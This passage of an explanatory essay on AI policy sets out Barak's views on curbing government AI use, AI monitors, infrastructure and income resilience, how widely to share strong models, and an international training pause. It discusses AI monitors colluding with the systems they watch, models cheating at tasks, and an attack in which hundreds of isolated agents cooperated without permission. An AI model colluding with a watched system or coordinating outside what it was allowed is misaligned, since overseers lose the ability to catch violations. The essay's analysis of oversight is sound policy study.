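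**Limits on government use of AI** work early, while officials are still gaining power lawfully. A legislature could require a human to approve every detention, or prohibit agencies from combining databases to identify protesters. Barak wants laws against AI surveillance and power grabs, and believes Americans of both parties broadly support such laws.

Such limits have a mixed record. American intelligence agencies secretly collected phone records in bulk for years with the approval of a special court. Congress ended the programme in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. AI systems doing the work of human staff might never leak such a secret.

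**Oversight bodies with strong AI**, such as courts and legislatures that use it to search government records, would rely less on leaks. This assumes that the AI monitors are trustworthy, which Barak defends with an idea he calls "bounded misalignment". He argues that today's models may cheat at a task or misunderstand it, but don't covertly pursue unrelated goals of their own. A monitor with different instructions therefore has no reason to cover for the system it is watching.

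If that is right, adding monitors helps a great deal. Suppose that each one misses 20% of violations and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that three of them all miss the same violation is

0.2³ = 0.8%

If the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance could stay close to 20%. Adding more monitors won't help if they collude with the system they are monitoring.

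The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this argument, because hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperated without permission. But they seemed to be pursuing something related to their test, as Barak would expect, and none had been told to monitor the others. The attack therefore doesn't refute him, but it is a good reason to use monitors from different developers. There is still very little evidence that a legislature could use AI to restrain its own government, particularly one that refused to hand over the records.

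**Infrastructure that people can run by hand** stops a computer failure from becoming a long blackout. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. Crews restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment manually, because it still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A utility that removes the controls or lets experienced staff go loses this protection without noticing until it needs it. Manual operation is slower and more expensive, and it can't repair a transformer physically destroyed in an attack.

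**Income support** keeps lost wages from leading to unrest and a failing state. Governments can provide it quickly if they want to. During the pandemic, the United States sent money to most households and expanded payments to parents. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, fell to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 when much of the help ended.

This is good evidence that payments can protect people from a sudden loss of income, but it also shows that support can end while people still need it. It is weaker evidence about how payments would work after a permanent fall in the demand for labour, when some countries might lack the revenue to keep paying. Even with payments, workers would have lost the power to strike.

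**Stocks and plans for recovery**, including seeds, spare parts and printed instructions, make a collapse less likely to become permanent if the other measures fail. In 2015, scientists withdrew seeds from the Svalbard vault in Norway because war had cut them off from their seed bank near Aleppo. They grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning seeds to Svalbard two years later. However, they could still use aeroplanes, laboratories and foreign money, which survivors of a worldwide collapse might not have.

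Sienicki and Sienicki ask only whether people keep or can restore enough capacity for a viable future, which doesn't require rebuilding today's economy. A simple pump that a village can mend may therefore be more useful than a stock of advanced chips. Where supplies are kept also matters. One huge, centrally controlled food reserve would be efficient, but whoever seized it would have power over everyone who needed to eat. Many local stores would be harder to capture, though some would probably be badly run.

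### Control or distribution?

The food reserve is a small example of a conflict that Barak thinks occurs throughout AI policy, where some dangers are a reason to control AI more tightly and others are a reason to distribute it more widely. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted companies makes it harder for a terrorist to use them, but gives the people with access an advantage over everyone else. Wider distribution gives citizens and rival companies a means of defence, but puts the same abilities within reach of more criminals.

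A simple model shows why neither extreme looks attractive. Suppose that *n* organisations have the strongest AI. Each adds 0.1% to the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse, while the chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 5% divided by *n*, because rivals can resist. The combined yearly risk is roughly

0.1% × *n* + 5% ÷ *n*

| Organisations with access | Misuse | Seizure of power | Combined |
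|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.05% | about 10% |

The risk is lowest with about seven organisations. If better monitoring cut the misuse risk from each one by 90%, the safest number would rise to about 22 and the combined risk would fall to 0.4%. Safety work can therefore make it reasonable to share AI more widely, so the two aims don't always conflict.

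The best number of organisations also depends on which disasters people could recover from. If a seizure of power would be permanent and we count it as five times as bad as a misuse disaster, the best number in the original example rises from seven to 16. If misuse could cause extinction, the best number would fall. These numbers are invented, and real organisations might conspire instead of keeping one another in check. The calculation also doesn't work if a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, since nobody can count the users afterwards.

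Barak thinks AI favours defenders in cybersecurity, so he would put at least as much effort into getting it to them as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where restrictions on what models will answer can "buy time" for better screening of DNA orders, faster vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks. He doesn't expect the restrictions to stay effective, because openly available models keep improving.

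Barak also thinks that monitoring can deter misuse better than refusals alone. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well try an American model, but has much more to lose if the attempt might expose the whole plan. But monitoring requires companies to look at what people ask, and privacy is one of the main protections against a totalitarian state. Barak would let only AI monitors see the data, with strict rules about what they may report and how long anyone keeps it. This might work under a decent government, but a bad one could change the rules and use the system for surveillance.

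One objection to Barak is that some models are too dangerous to release, however carefully a company monitors them. He answers that they would then be used only for national security and for building the next models, which are the riskiest uses. Failures there can also go unnoticed, whereas millions of users would find many of them. This is a good argument against assuming that secrecy is safe, but it doesn't show that release is safe, because a secret failure may harm one agency while a released model could help someone start a pandemic.

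The American laws lean towards control in how they handle information, since they keep incident reports out of public records, partly to protect security and trade secrets. In California, officials may pass the reports to the legislature and the governor, but journalists can't demand them. If the government is part of the danger, this secrecy may leave the people best placed to resist it with the least information.

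### What would an international pause do?

A pause on frontier training would temporarily stop companies and governments from building more powerful models. Barak points out that a pause could also cover other activities, such as improving existing models, AI research in general, or serving models that people already use. The scope matters because a company barred from training a new model could still use its best existing one privately.

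He finds the most convincing argument for a pause to be that it would let safety research catch up. He is less confident that society would use the time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly to Covid but have been slow on climate change. A pause might not reduce competition between companies either. If they could still sell their current models, they might compete even harder for customers before training resumed.

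A pause might also entrench whoever was ahead. Barak compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons in a privileged position. The leaders would keep their lead if everyone had to stop where they were, but a fixed limit on capability would let others catch up. AISI found open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so many groups might reach the limit within a year. That would reduce the concentration of power and increase the risk of misuse, the opposite of what people usually expect from a pause.

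Openness requirements are one response to the worry about entrenchment. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, combines its controls with complete transparency about research and broad access to AI, which pleasantly surprised Barak. If outsiders can see what the leading laboratories are doing, a laboratory or government will find it harder to build a secret advantage. But published research would also help anyone who wanted to cheat on a pause, so complete openness suits a pause best if inspectors can monitor the computers.

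Independent verification would be difficult. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity, but a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. If the agreement allowed safety research, inspectors would also have to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable, and the two often overlap. Very intrusive inspections could solve some of these problems, but giving inspectors access to every major data centre in the world would create another.

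The Illinois rules on auditors' independence are a modest starting point for an international inspectorate, which would need far more than rules about fees. Rival countries could each supply some of the inspectors, so that no government controlled them all. The inspectors could report violations but leave any penalty to a separate body. The agreement could also expire unless its members voted to renew it. These safeguards would make the inspectorate less likely to become a world government by accident. They would also slow the response to violations, and if a few months of secret training could give a violator a decisive lead, that delay could defeat the purpose of the pause.
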